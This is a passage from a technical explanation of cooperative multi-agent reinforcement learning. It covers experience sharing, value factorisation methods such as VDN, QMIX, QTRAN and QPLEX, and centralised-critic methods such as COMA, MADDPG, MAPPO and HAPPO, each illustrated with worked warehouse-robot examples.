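Agents can also share experience without a joint buffer. Robot 2 might pass robot 1 a record of its own observation, action, reward and next observation, and robot 1 would train on it as though the experience were its own. Unlike a joint transition, this record doesn't include what the other robots were doing, so sharing it doesn't solve non-stationarity. Sharing is meant to help with exploration. When rewards are rare, one agent's success can speed up learning for all of them, if they have the same kinds of observations and actions.

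*Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) describes a method in which each agent keeps its own network but learns from every other agent's latest trajectory. The method also uses an importance weight, but the weight compares two agents' policies at the same time instead of one teammate's policy at two times. If robot 2 lifted a shelf with probability 0.8, and robot 1 would have lifted it with probability 0.2 given the same observation, robot 1 gives the record a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

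The four test environments included the Robotic Warehouse, which was released with the paper. On its hardest task, agents that shared experience reached a final return about 70% higher than independent agents and about 160% higher than a single network shared by all agents. Sharing experience added less than 3% to the running time. QMIX and MADDPG, which do use joint information, showed no sign of learning on most of the tasks, although QMIX did about as well as experience sharing on a cooperative foraging task, and MADDPG did so on a pursuit task. In a version of StarCraft with a reward only at the end of the battle, agents that shared experience did better than independent ones, but they had learned to run away.

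Sharing experience helped less when Christianos and colleagues applied it to Q-learning agents with replay buffers. Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that the agents shared too much. In their method, each agent keeps its own buffer and shares only the transitions with the largest errors in its value estimates. It compares each new error with those of its last 1,500 transitions and shares the transition if the error is in, for example, the top 10%.

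In Pursuit, a game in which several agents must tag a target from different sides, selective sharing raised the total reward after 800,000 training steps from 181.4 to 454.5. Sharing everything, which amounts to one common pool, did not help and in the long run gave slightly lower rewards than no sharing. Sharing a small random selection didn't help much. The best results came from sharing between 1% and 10% of transitions. Compared with a single network shared by all agents, selective sharing did better in Pursuit, about as well in a second game and worse in a third.

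Gerstgrasser and colleagues concentrated on games that reward each agent separately. The warehouse rewards the whole team, so robot 3 may receive a point for turning left in an empty corner when robot 1 makes a delivery. The unexpected point would produce a large error, so robot 3 would share the useless record with the others. The researchers suggest that a credit assignment method such as QMIX might solve this, but they did not test the combination.

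### Fresh joint batches instead of replay

CTDE doesn't require a replay buffer. On-policy methods, such as COMA and MAPPO, learn from episodes that the current policies have just produced and then discard them. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), which introduced COMA, names more sample-efficient variants as future work. MAPPO's batch holds the same kinds of information as a joint buffer, including the state and all the agents' observations and actions, but the algorithm empties it before each round of data collection.

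MAPPO reuses each batch for several passes before discarding it. Its policy changes between passes, so the algorithm corrects for the difference using the ratio of the new to the old probability of each agent's own action. Tens of passes are common in single-agent control tasks, but Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found that MAPPO needed fewer on StarCraft maps. It did well with 5 or 10 passes and consistently learned worse policies with 15. They suspect non-stationarity, since more passes allow all the agents' policies to change more at once. If they are right, data can become stale even within a single batch.

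Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO, which discards its data instead of keeping it in a replay buffer, did at least as well as QMIX on most StarCraft maps with the same number of samples. Many researchers had assumed that PPO would need far more experience than methods with replay, such as QMIX.

Algorithms of the VDN type do not need replay either, although they had always used it. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* introduced PQN, a form of Q-learning that runs many copies of the environment in parallel and trains on a few recent steps from each. It stabilises learning mainly by normalising the signals inside the network. Combined with VDN, it outperformed both MAPPO and QMIX on Smax, a fast version of the StarCraft benchmark, and learned to coordinate in the hardest scenarios in about 10 minutes, compared with an hour for QMIX. It also outperformed VDN with a replay buffer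 in the cooking game Overcooked. Adding a buffer of a million experiences to PQN did not change its final performance but made training take about six times as long. These gains depend on a simulator that can run many copies efficiently on a graphics card. The case for replay is stronger where experience is hard to collect, as with physical robots.

Researchers continue to use both approaches. *ACPO*, whose main method is on-policy, also tests a variant with a replay buffer against MADDPG on simulated robot bodies, and notes that reusing data allows several updates for each step of experience. For teams of language models, the effect of older data depends on the task. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) tested two algorithms that learn from preferences between the models' outputs, training them on data from several iterations earlier. The older data lowered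 both algorithms' scores on a coding benchmark and a function-calling benchmark, made little difference in summarisation, and raised one algorithm's score on a travel task. The paper attributes the lower scores to more recently trained models writing better examples to learn from, an explanation that would apply equally to a single model.

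## Algorithms that split a team value into one value per agent

A learner could use the joint experience in the buffer to estimate Q(**h**, **a**), the value of each joint action **a** given the joint history **h**, but that function needs 125 outputs for the three warehouse robots, and no robot could evaluate it alone after training. Value factorisation avoids both problems by giving each robot its own small value function. During training, the algorithm combines these functions into a team value and corrects that value using the team reward. After training, each robot keeps its own function and picks the action with the highest value.

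*Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers use the word "factorisation" in two ways. VDN and QMIX split the network but estimate one global value, usually from one global reward. Older work on graph-structured problems uses local rewards, so it can estimate each agent's part of the value directly. This section covers methods of the first kind, which also appear outside games and robotics. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), on communication within teams of language models, describes the same scheme, in which a central function combines the agents' values.

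### The individual-global-max condition

Splitting the value is safe only if the robots' separate choices add up to the choice that a central controller would make. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this condition individual-global-max (IGM). The functions Q₁, …, Qₙ satisfy IGM for Q at the joint history **h** if

arg max Q(**h**, **a**) = ( arg max Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, arg max Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) ),

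where the maximum on the left runs over joint actions and each maximum on the right runs over one agent's actions. If there are ties, a common version requires only that every combination of individually best actions is among the best joint actions.

IGM helps in training as well as at execution. The learning target in Q-learning contains a maximum over the next joint action. With three agents and five actions each, IGM lets the algorithm find this maximum by comparing 3 × 5 = 15 values instead of 5³ = 125.

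The condition concerns only which actions have the highest values. It does not require Q₁ to predict any reward, which is why Amato calls the per-agent functions utilities. Adding 5 to all of robot 1's values and subtracting 5 from all of robot 2's would change neither the sum of their values nor the actions they choose.

For a single joint history, IGM is trivial to satisfy by giving each agent's part of the best joint action the value 1 and everything else 0. Satisfying it across joint histories is harder because one local history belongs to many of them. In the earlier example where only robot 1 can sense which shelf customers want, robot 2 has the same history in both cases, so no Q₂ can be right in both. Son and colleagues call a task factorisable if IGM can hold at every joint history. If a task is not factorisable, a better way of combining the values will not help.

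### VDN: a plain sum

Sunehag and colleagues illustrate the "lazy agent" problem behind VDN with a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals. When the weaker player shoots, the result is worse on average, so that player learns not to shoot. VDN approximates the team value by the sum of the players' own value functions:

Q(**h**, **a**) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

IGM holds automatically for the sum, since the way to maximise it is to maximise each term. The algorithm minimises the squared error

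L = [ y − Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ]², with y = r + γ Σ max Qᵢ⁻(hᵢ′, aᵢ′).

The minus sign marks a target network, a copy of the agent's network that the algorithm refreshes only now and then, so that the target does not shift with every update. One training step, in Amato's version of the algorithm, goes as follows for the warehouse robots:

1. At one step of a stored episode, the robots moved forward, waited and turned left, and the team earned 1.
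2. Each robot's network outputs five values for its own history. The algorithm keeps the values of the actions taken, say 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, which sum to 0.8.
3. Each target network outputs values for the next history. The highest are, say, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.6.
4. With γ = 0.9, the target is y = 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.54, so the error is 0.74.
5. Gradient descent pushes all three chosen values up, and equally hard, because each enters the sum with a weight of 1.
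6. The algorithm moves on to the next step of the episode. Every so many episodes, it copies the current weights into the target networks.

Step 5 gives robot 3, which turned left in an empty corner, as much credit as robot 1, which made the delivery. This is corrected over many samples, because robot 3 also turns left in empty corners when nobody is delivering anything, and those samples lower the value of that action. By contrast, the team nearly always receives a reward when robot 1 has a delivery point straight ahead.

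Splitting the team value into a sum of per-agent values works best when the reward is itself a sum of separate parts. Sunehag and colleagues show that if each part depends on only one agent's observation and action, the team value splits into matching terms. Even then, a teammate can affect an agent's future rewards by getting in its way, so a function of the agent's own history only approximates that agent's term.

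### QMIX: any monotonic combination

VDN ignores the true state, although the simulator supplies it, and its sum always has the same form. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, observed that IGM does not need a sum. They replaced it with a small neural network, the mixing network, which takes the agents' chosen values and outputs a team value

Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

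The constraint means that raising one agent's value, with the others held fixed, never lowers the team's. This is enough to guarantee IGM. If the agents start from any joint action and switch, one at a time, to their individually best actions, no switch lowers that agent's Qᵢ, so no switch lowers Q_tot. The final joint action is therefore at least as good as any starting one, which makes it a best joint action.

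QMIX enforces the constraint by taking the absolute values of the mixing network's weights, which makes them non-negative. The bias terms, which don't depend on the agents' values, can have either sign. Hypernetworks, which are networks that output another network's weights, generate the mixing weights from the true state. A hypernetwork can respond to the state in any way and still output non-negative weights. If the state were fed directly into the mixing network, the non-negative weights would prevent the team value from falling as any state variable rose, even one that should lower it, such as the number of blocked aisles.

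State-dependent weights also change how strongly the team's error affects each agent's value. Suppose that when robot 1 is next to the delivery point, the mixing network effectively weights the three robots' values by 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The same error then produces a gradient nine times as large for robot 1's value as for robot 3's, whereas VDN would produce equal gradients.

The mixing network and hypernetworks require little communication during training. According to *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer paper on QMIX, each agent only has to send its action values to the mixing network and receive gradients back. But the mixing network has one input per agent, which becomes a problem when the team changes size.

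A small game devised by Rashid and colleagues shows the benefit of QMIX's extra freedom over VDN. Agent 1 first chooses which of two games the pair will play next. The first always gives a reward of 7. The second gives 0 if both agents choose A, 1 if they choose differently and 8 if both choose B. The best-fitting sum of per-agent values puts (B, B) in the second game at 6.5, and the trained VDN learned 6.51. Because this is less than 7, VDN's agent 1 chooses the first game and the team gets 7 instead of 8. QMIX can represent the second game exactly, because B is better than A whatever the other agent does, and it learned to get the reward of 8.

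The second game is the one described earlier, in which two robots meet in a wide aisle. The payoff is 1 if they keep to matching sides and pass, and 0 if they collide. The best-fitting sum gives every joint action 0.5, so robots trained with VDN have no reason to prefer either side. The best monotonic fit gives one matching pair the value 1 and the other three joint actions ⅓. This undervalues the other matching pair, but the robots favour matching sides and pass.

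### A game that defeats both

Son and colleagues designed a harder test in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The team receives 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The table compares these payoffs with three approximations.

| Joint action | Payoff | Best sum | Value learned by QMIX | A better monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.22 | about −8 | 8 |
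| Exactly one chooses A | −12 | −4.89 | about −8 | −6 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.56 | about 0 | −6 |

When all nine joint actions count equally, the sum with the smallest squared error gives each action a value that depends on its average payoff. A averages (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33, while B and C average −4, so both agents avoid A and earn 0 instead of 8. Son and colleagues trained VDN on the game with fully random exploration for 20,000 steps, and one agent chose C and the other chose B.

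The outcome depends on how often the data contain each joint action. If the other agent chooses A with probability p, then A has an average reward of 20p − 12 and each alternative has −12p, so A is better once p exceeds 0.375. Random exploration with three actions gives p = 0.333, which is slightly too low. Agents that already tended to choose A would learn to keep choosing it.

The trained QMIX also avoided action A. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) presents the best monotonic fit for this game as one that assigns −12 to every joint action that includes an A, and so leads the agents to the wrong choice. But that fit has a total squared error of 400, while the fit QMIX learned has 320, and the fit in the last column has 288 and ranks (A, A) first. A monotonic function could therefore have led the agents to the right choice in this game, but QMIX's training settled on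 a worse fit.

The limit is real in a harder version of the game from *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020), which raises the payoffs of (B, B) and (C, C) from 0 to 6. In this version, a monotonic function that ranks (A, A) first has a squared error of at least 486. One that gives −8 to every joint action with an A, 6 to (B, B) and 2 to the rest has an error of 344. Minimising the error exactly would therefore lead both agents away from A.

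Both versions are non-monotonic because an agent's best action depends on what the other agent does at the same moment. A is the best reply to A and the worst reply to B. A single fixed ranking of an agent's actions cannot represent this, but it doesn't need to as long as A ranks first.

### Weighted QMIX: fitting the good actions first

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixing network but changes the loss. It multiplies the squared error of each joint action by a weight, which is 1 for joint actions that may be optimal and a smaller number α for the others. In the harder game, if (A, A) has weight 1 and every other joint action has weight 0.1, the error of the correct fit drops from 486 to 48.6. The wrong fit now has the larger error, 264.8, of which 256 comes from valuing (A, A) at −8 instead of 8.

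In practice the algorithm doesn't know which joint action is optimal, so it also estimates the team value with a second network, which has no monotonic constraint and is used only in training. Rashid and colleagues tried two weighting rules. The central rule gives full weight to the joint action that the agents currently prefer and to any joint action whose target exceeds the estimated value of the preferred one. The optimistic rule gives full weight to every joint action whose target exceeds the monotonic network's current estimate. To compute the learning target, the algorithm chooses the next joint action with the agents' own functions and evaluates it with the unconstrained network, which avoids searching over all joint actions.

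Rashid and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting with full observability and exact tables, some positive α makes the weighted fit pick the correct joint action. Amato notes that their convergence proof does not apply to partial observability or to neural networks. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a payoff table in which the agents cannot settle on the optimal action for any α.

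A game with two agents and two actions each shows how this can happen. Let the team's reward be 4 for (A, A), −10 for (A, B), and 3 for both (B, A) and (B, B), with agent 1's action first. If agent 1 ranks A above B, a monotonic function must give (A, B) at least as high a value as (B, B). The best fit sets both to −3.5, with a weighted squared error of 84.5α. If agent 1 ranks B above A, the function can give (A, A) and (B, A) the same value, just under 4, and fit the other two exactly, with an error below α. The second fit has the smaller error however small α is, so agent 1 chooses B and the team earns 3 instead of 4. The theorem holds only if ties for the highest value are always broken in favour of the right action, and agent 1 cannot ensure that when it chooses by its own values.

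### QTRAN: a sum that may be wrong elsewhere

QTRAN returns to VDN's sum but no longer requires it to equal the team value. A separate, unconstrained network learns the true Q(**h**, **a**), and the sum only has to peak at the same place. Let **ā** be the joint action made up of the agents' individually best actions. Son and colleagues require that

Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + V(**h**) − Q(**h**, **a**) = 0 if **a** = **ā**, and ≥ 0 otherwise,

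where V(**h**) is a correction for what the agents cannot observe. The sum must be exact at the agents' own choice and may overestimate everything else. IGM follows in one line, because the true value of any other joint action is at most its sum, which is at most the sum at **ā**, which equals the true value of **ā**.

In the original matrix game, the values Qᵢ(A) = 4 and Qᵢ(B) = Qᵢ(C) = 0 meet the condition with V = 0. Their sum is 8 for (A, A), which is exact. The sum is 4 when only one agent chooses A, which overestimates the true payoff of −12 by 16, and 0 when neither does. Each agent's highest value is for A, so both choose it. Son and colleagues' trained network found a similar solution, with individual values for A of 3.84 and 4.16.

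QTRAN enforces the condition by adding two terms to the usual loss for the unconstrained network, one for the equality and one for the inequality. The inequality is loose, so a bad joint action may have a sum almost as high as the best one's. A variant, QTRAN-alt, tightens the inequality by requiring its two sides to be equal for at least one of each agent's actions, given the other agents' actions.

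QTRAN's loss terms encourage IGM but do not guarantee it. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why QTRAN did worst in their StarCraft comparison, despite solving the matrix games. They reason that exploration follows the agents' individual choices, so when those choices stop matching the joint optimum, the training data get worse too. Son and colleagues present QTRAN as able to factorise any factorisable task, but Amato points out that their proof shows only that solutions of QTRAN's form satisfy IGM, not that every function satisfying IGM has that form.

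### QPLEX: weights that depend on the joint action

QPLEX builds IGM into the network, as QMIX does, but without QMIX's restriction. It first splits each agent's function into the value of its best action, Vᵢ = max Qᵢ, and an advantage, Aᵢ = Qᵢ − Vᵢ. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The team value is then

Q(**h**, **a**) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ λᵢ(**h**, **a**) Aᵢ, with every λᵢ > 0.

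Before this step, QPLEX also multiplies each agent's values by a positive weight and adds a shift. Both depend on the joint information, and neither changes the agent's ranking of its actions. If every agent takes its best action, all the advantages are zero and the team value is Σ Vᵢ. If any agent takes a worse action, its negative advantage is multiplied by a positive weight λᵢ, which lowers the team value. IGM therefore holds for any positive λs. If they all equal 1, the team value is the sum of the agents' rescaled values.

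The method is flexible because the λs can depend on the joint action. In the original matrix game, suppose each agent values A at 4 and B and C at 3, so that Σ Vᵢ = 8 and the advantage of B or C is −1. When one agent deviates from A, setting its λ to 20 gives the correct payoff of 8 − 20 = −12. When both deviate, setting each λ to 4 gives the correct payoff of 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. QMIX cannot reproduce every payoff exactly in this way because its weights depend on the state but not on the actions.

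Wang and colleagues proved that QPLEX can represent every function that satisfies IGM if its networks are large enough to approximate any function. In their matrix games, a larger network for the λs learned faster, but they used a small one for StarCraft because large networks become hard to train in complex tasks.

Amato's second qualification is that the proof assumes weights that depend on the joint history, while common implementations of QPLEX and weighted QMIX compute them from the true state alone. Two joint histories can lead to the same state, for example one in which robot 2 has sensed the shelf that blocks aisle 4 and one in which it hasn't. The best plan, and so the value of a joint action, can differ between these histories, but weights that depend only on the state are the same for both. QPLEX therefore no longer covers the full IGM class when the state replaces the joint history.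 Amato has no objection to using the state in addition to the history, since the agents still choose their actions by their local functions.

A restricted function can also make learning unstable. Wang and colleagues tested this in an environment with two agents and two states, with completely random exploration. The values that VDN and QMIX learned grew without limit, while those of QPLEX, QTRAN and weighted QMIX converged. Bootstrapping plausibly explains the difference, because an error that the function cannot avoid in one state enters the learning target for another and grows as the updates repeat.

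### Why a complete function can still settle on the wrong action

An algorithm that can represent the correct joint values may still fail to learn them. In a pursuit game with eight agents, where a lone attempt to catch the prey carried a 2-point penalty, Rashid and colleagues found that QPLEX failed to learn the task even though it can represent any joint values, while weighted QMIX succeeded.

Tao and colleagues offer an explanation. In these methods, the agents' current best joint action affects the loss, for example by determining which errors receive full weight. Training changes the agents' values, which may change their best joint action and so change the loss again. Tao and colleagues call a joint action a stable point if it is still the best after the values are fitted under the loss it produces. Training can end at any stable point. Earlier analyses mostly showed that training stays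 at the optimal action if it starts there, but not where it ends up from other starting points.

By this analysis, QPLEX has several suboptimal stable points in some games. The original matrix game illustrates how they can arise. If both agents currently rank B first, QPLEX cannot value (A, A) above (B, B). The best compromise is to value both at 4, halfway between their true payoffs of 8 and 0, and to fit everything else exactly. A small move towards A would then make the −12s harder to fit. Wang and colleagues' QPLEX did find (A, A) in this game, so training does not always get stuck at a suboptimal point. The only stable point of a related method, ResQ, is the optimal action, but it is weakly stable, so training can find that action and lose it again.

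Tao and colleagues' remedy, multi-round value factorisation (MRVF), fits the payoffs over several rounds instead of seeking a single perfect fit. After each round it subtracts the payoff of the chosen joint action from all payoffs and sets negative results to zero. If the first round ends at (B, B), with a payoff of 0, then in the second round (A, A) is worth 8 and everything else is worth 0, because the −12s have become 0. Without the penalties that had led the agents to avoid A, even a plain sum of per-agent values ranks A first. Each round should therefore end at a better action than the last, until only the best one is left. MRVF did better than earlier methods on pursuit tasks with heavy penalties and on StarCraft.

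### When the real environment differs from the simulator

All these methods assume that the environment at execution is the one the agents trained in. Robust reinforcement learning for a single agent drops this assumption by considering a set of possible environments and valuing each action by its worst outcome over the set. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) show in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* that IGM can break if each agent in a team does the same.

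Suppose that demand in a warehouse follows either a winter or a summer pattern, and nobody knows which. Robot 1 can work in the north, which is worth 4 in winter and 0 in summer, or in the south, which is worth 1 either way. Robot 2 handles summer goods, worth 0 in winter and 5 in summer. Robot 1's own worst case is 0 in the north and 1 in the south, so it goes south. The team's total is 4 in winter and 5 in summer if robot 1 goes north, and 1 in winter and 6 in summer if it goes south. The team's worst case is therefore 4 with north and 1 with south, so robot 1 should go north. It goes south only because it prepares for summer, when robot 2 would make up for robot 1 earning nothing.

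Qu and colleagues solve this by defining every agent's values in the same worst-case environment, the one that minimises the team value of the best robust joint action. In the example, that environment is winter, when north is worth 4 to robot 1 and south is worth 1, so robot 1 goes north. They proved that IGM then holds for the robust team value if the agents' values can satisfy ordinary IGM in each possible environment. If the real environment is in the set, the robust value is also a lower bound on the true one.

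This works with VDN, QMIX and QTRAN and changes only the learning target. In one version, the next state follows the simulator with probability 1 − ρ and is otherwise the worst possible state. The target becomes r + γ(1 − ρ)Q′, where Q′ is the estimated value of the next step, which amounts to lowering the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, the VDN target computed above falls from 1.54 to 1 + 0.81 × 0.6 = 1.486. The derivation assumes a "fail state" that represents the worst outcome, and the theory also assumes that the agents' combined observations reveal the full state. The robust versions generally performed better under unfamiliar conditions in simulated building climate control and StarCraft, but in StarCraft the gains shrank once ρ was too large because the agents became overcautious.

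## Algorithms that train local policies with a central critic

Value factorisation restricts the form of the team value so that each agent can choose its action by comparing its own values. Actor-critic methods do not need this restriction because the actors choose the actions, so the critic can receive every agent's history and action and represent any team value. Actors can also output continuous actions, such as wheel speeds, which an agent could not compare one by one.

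### The basic scheme

The critic estimates Q(**h**, **a**), the expected return if the agents take joint action **a** after joint history **h** and then follow their current policies. Each actor improves by following the gradient

∇J = E[ Q(**h**, **a**) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ],

where J is the team's expected return, the gradients are with respect to agent i's own parameters, and the average runs over the histories and actions that the current policies produce. The term ∇ log πᵢ is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and Q sets how far to move. Only Q depends on the other agents' information. Amato gives the steps in this order:

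1. Each agent starts with an empty history and samples an action from its actor.
2. The team acts and receives a reward r. Each agent adds its own action and new observation to its history.
3. Each agent samples its next action from its actor, which gives the next joint action **a**′.
4. The algorithm computes the critic's error, δ = r + γQ(**h**′, **a**′) − Q(**h**, **a**), and adjusts the critic to reduce it.
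5. The algorithm moves each actor along its own gradient, using the critic's value of the joint action.
6. The sampled next action becomes the current one, and the loop continues until the episode ends.

Step 4 uses the next actions that the agents sampled, whereas VDN and QMIX use the best ones. The critic therefore estimates what the separate policies achieve now, not what a central controller could achieve.

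Most implementations replace Q with the advantage, Q(**h**, **a**) − V(**h**), which measures how much better the joint action is than the team's average behaviour. Subtracting the baseline V(**h**) reduces noise in the gradient, and because V(**h**) does not depend on the action, the average gradient stays the same. The critic then only has to learn V, since r + γV(**h**′) is a sample of Q. Suppose robot 1 makes a delivery that earns a reward of 1, V(**h**) is 0.7, V(**h**′) is 0.6 and γ is 0.9. The advantage is then 1 + 0.54 − 0.7 = 0.84. If robot 1 gave each of its five actions a probability of 0.2, one update with a learning rate of 0.5 on the actor's action scores raises the probability of the chosen action to 0.28.

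As with VDN, robot 3 receives the same credit for turning left in an empty corner, and correcting this takes many samples. Under suitable assumptions, the scheme converges to a local optimum, but the noise grows with the number of agents exploring at once.

### COMA: comparing an action with its alternatives

COMA reduces this noise by giving each agent its own baseline. Suppose that robots 1 and 2 each go left or right with probability ½, and the critic has learned these values:

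| | Robot 2 goes left | Robot 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes left | 10 | 4 |
| Robot 1 goes right | 0 | 2 |

The average value is 4. If robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right, the ordinary advantage is 4 − 4 = 0 for both, so neither actor changes, even though the value would have been 10 if robot 2 had also gone left.

COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages over what the agent itself might have done:

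Aᵢ(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, a′)),

where **a**₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions and the sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′. With robot 1 fixed at left, robot 2's actions are worth 10 and 4. The baseline is ½ · 10 + ½ · 4 = 7, and the advantages are +3 for left and −3 for right. Robot 1 gets a different baseline. With robot 2 fixed at right, its actions are worth 4 and 2, so going left has an advantage of +1.

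The baseline does not bias the gradient. In this example, the derivative of log π₂ with respect to robot 2's score for "left" is +½ if it goes left and −½ if it goes right. Without a baseline, the two possible updates are 10 · ½ = 5 and 4 · (−½) = −2, which average 1.5. With the baseline, they are 3 · ½ and (−3) · (−½), so both are 1.5. The baseline keeps the average the same and removes the noise from robot 2's own choice. Any baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action adds zero to the gradient on average, because the agent's probabilities sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero.

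The idea comes from difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a default action. This usually requires an extra simulation for each agent, and someone has to choose the default action. COMA uses the critic instead. The critic stays small because it takes the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each action of a single agent. For the three warehouse robots, this means five outputs instead of 125, and one pass through the network gives all the values the baseline needs.

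*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* tested COMA in small StarCraft battles where each unit could see only as far as a ranged unit can shoot. To isolate the effect of the baseline, it also tested one variant that learned Q but subtracted the ordinary state value V, and another that learned only V. The table gives average win percentages, including those for a hand-written rule that made units advance and attack one enemy at a time.

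| Team on each side | COMA | Q minus V | V only | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 83 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 67 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 65 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 36 | 63 |

The counterfactual baseline helped in every battle, though by only four points in the easiest. On the mixed team, the hand-written rule beat all the learned policies. According to Amato, few researchers use COMA now because newer methods tend to do better.

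### MADDPG: continuous actions and separate rewards

MADDPG's actors are deterministic, so each one maps an observation to a single action such as a speed. There are no action probabilities to raise or lower. The algorithm instead uses the slope of the critic, which indicates whether a slightly higher or lower action would be worth more:

∇J = E[ ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∂Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ)/∂aᵢ ], evaluated at aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ).

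Here μᵢ is agent i's policy, and x is the critic's shared information, such as all the agents' observations. Suppose two robots carry a long shelf together and the critic has learned the value −(a₁ − a₂)², which falls as their speeds a₁ and a₂ diverge. If robot 1 moves at 1.0 and robot 2 at 0.6, the slope with respect to a₁ is −2 · 0.4 = −0.8, so robot 1 should slow down. If robot 1's speed is a weight w times an observation of 0.5, the gradient for w is 0.5 · (−0.8) = −0.4.

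During training, each agent adds random noise to its action in order to explore, and the algorithm stores the joint experience in a replay buffer. Each critic's target is

yᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ⁻(x′, μ₁⁻(o₁′), …, μₙ⁻(oₙ′)),

where the minus signs mark target networks. After every update, the target networks move a small fraction of the way towards the current ones.

Lowe and colleagues give each agent its own critic because they also allow agents to have separate rewards. A team with a single reward needs only one critic.

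MADDPG has two weaknesses for teams with partial views. Its actors use only the latest observation, which Amato would replace with the history. When the algorithm updates one actor, it also takes the other agents' actions from the buffer, so robot 1 may learn to match a speed that robot 2 no longer chooses. MADDPG is no longer widely used, but many other methods have adopted its central critic.

### MAPPO: limiting the size of each update

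MAPPO limits each update by clipping, as PPO does. Let ρ be the ratio of the new to the old probability of an agent's chosen action. The actors maximise the average, over all samples and agents, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where A is the advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. There is also a small bonus for policies that remain random, which encourages exploration.

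Suppose ε = 0.2 and the old probability was 0.5. If the advantage is +3 and the new probability is 0.7, then ρ = 1.4. The unclipped term is 4.2 and the clipped term is 3.6, so the objective is the smaller value, 3.6. A new probability of 0.6 already gives 3.6, so raising it further does not increase the objective. If the advantage is −3, lowering the probability below 0.4 does not increase the objective either. But if the probability of this bad action has risen to 0.7, the unclipped term is −4.2 and the clipped term is −3.6. The objective is then −4.2, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

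Yu and colleagues recommend keeping ε below 0.2. In their StarCraft tests, a value of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently high and more stable final results, while values of 0.2 and above often led to worse policies. They suspect non-stationarity is the cause, as with repeated passes over the same batch.

MAPPO's critic estimates V without taking actions as input. It learns to predict the return that followed each time step, and a similar clipping rule limits how far its estimates move. Yu and colleagues also standardise these returns, which helped most in a task where they ranged from below −200 to 0. The advantage averages the critic's errors over several future steps. MAPPO has no counterfactual baseline, so if the critic's input is the same for all agents, they receive the same advantage.

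The choice of input turned out to matter a great deal in StarCraft:

| Critic's input | Weakness or benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All agents' observations joined together | Grows with the team and omits whatever no agent observes | Poor, especially in large teams |
| The game's own global state | Omits details such as the agent's identity and available actions | Better, but weak on harder maps |
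| Global state plus the agent's own observation | Contains both kinds of information, with some repetition | Strong |
| The same without the repeated features | Smaller, but somebody must find the overlap by hand | Strong, and better on several maps |

On a map with 27 marines against 30, for example, removing the repeated features raised the median win rate from 85.9% to 93.8%. More information therefore did not always help. Its size and relevance to the agent also mattered.

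### HAPPO: updating one agent after another

In MAPPO, all the agents change their policies at once. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can lower the team's reward even if each agent's update would raise it on its own. In their example, two agents each draw a random number around their own mean, with variance 1, and the team's reward is the product of the two numbers. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. Each update can move a mean by at most 1. If each agent makes the largest move that would raise the reward with the other's mean fixed, the means become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.5625.

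Agent 1 would gain by raising its mean to 0.75, and agent 2 would gain by lowering its mean to −0.75. Either change alone gives an expected reward of 0.1875, but both together give −0.5625. If agent 1 changes its mean first, agent 2 can respond by raising its own to 1.25, which gives an expected reward of 0.9375.

HAPPO and a related method, HATRPO, update the agents in this way, in a random order. They rest on an identity that splits the joint advantage into a chain:

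A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

Each term measures what one agent's action adds once the earlier agents' actions are fixed, averaged over what the later agents might do. In the table of values for robots 1 and 2, going left is worth (10 + 4)/2 = 7 on average for robot 1, which is 3 above the overall average of 4. If robot 2 then also goes left, the value is 10, which is 3 above 7. The two terms sum to 6, the joint advantage of 10 − 4. The identity holds for any ordering of the agents and, unlike VDN or QMIX, requires no assumption about the form of the team value. COMA's advantages for the same joint action are 5 and 3, which sum to 8, because COMA measures each robot's contribution with the other robot already going left.

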